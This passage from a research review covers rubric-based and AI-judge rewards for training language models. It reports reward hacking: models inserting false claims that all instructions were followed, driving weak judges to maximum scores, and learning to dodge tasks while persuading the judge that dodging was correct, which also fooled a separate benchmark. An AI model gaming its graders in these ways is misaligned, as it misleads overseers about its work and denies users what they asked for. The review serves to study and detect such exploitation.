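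A more accurate judge helps a great deal. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the stronger judges rejected 15% to 21% of new credits on medical questions, and this share showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked partway through training and then got worse, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

He et al. saw models add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses. One test prompt asked for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation points. A model trained with an untuned judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and then kept rewriting the whole thing in the same response. To address this, the researchers used a better judge and added two requirements to every list, that the response be free of "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations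 and that it be complete.

They report that this solved the problem. The improved model did write a single clean invitation, but it has ten exclamation points. Removing an obvious trick doesn't mean the model has learned to follow the instruction.

A better judge can't make up for requirements missing from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues' run with GPT-OSS-120B produced long medical responses that lost to shorter ones when judged without a list. The researchers never trained a model with one overall score as the reward, so their results don't show whether that would have worked better.

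Two studies of instruction following found less damage. In *Autorubric*, a small training run raised the average share of credit on 81 validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and made responses a third shorter. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model. Scores on eight of nine types of IFEval requirement stayed level or improved. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a model on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The researchers compared responses from before and after training and saw no systematic loss of quality, but they give no measurements.

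These results fit the idea that explicit requirements are harder to satisfy with padding than medical checklists are. They also show why it helps to watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by having the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise faster, the model is probably learning to exploit that judge's mistakes.

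### How models exploit an overall score

A model trained on an overall score can still learn what impresses the judge, even though it has no list of requirements to game. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used these judges to train other models.

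Every model trained with a judge that scored without reasoning first ended up exploiting that judge. Most reached the judge's maximum score of 9, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the same models fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge a list of criteria for each instruction didn't prevent it, even though the list raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.88 to 0.90 (Krippendorff's alpha). The better results of a checklist-guided overall score than a sum in medicine therefore don't show that it is safe from exploitation.

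Judges that reasoned first seemed to work much better, since GPT-OSS-120B also gave very high scores to the models trained with them. When the researchers read the responses, they found that a model had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that avoiding it was correct. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark with a different judge. The model, a small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative writing tasks, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

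This weakens the usual argument that holistic benchmarks provide an independent check. A model that has learned to fool one AI judge may fool another, even if the benchmark avoids the kind of list of requirements the model trained on. Reading the responses revealed the problem immediately.

### A more accurate judge isn't always a better source of reward

The judge that best predicts human preferences doesn't always provide the best reward for training. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist scores picked the preferred response in 81% of difficult chat comparisons, compared with 90% for Skywork, but the model trained with the checklist met more requirements. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, likewise found that a more accurate reward doesn't necessarily produce a better model. When they trained their list writer further, its preferences became more accurate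 but its lists became less faithful.

The choice of judge can matter even when the list and formula stay the same. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper on rubric rewards that shares its title with the padding study, trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring responses on which the judges disagreed beat the best single judge, but simply averaging the judges' scores did not.

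None of the studies that compared rewards had people rate the trained models' responses. For instruction following, the most useful missing experiment would be to train one model on a plain overall score, another on an overall score from a judge that has read the list of requirements, and a third on a separate verdict on each requirement. People who hadn't seen the lists could then say which model had done what they asked.
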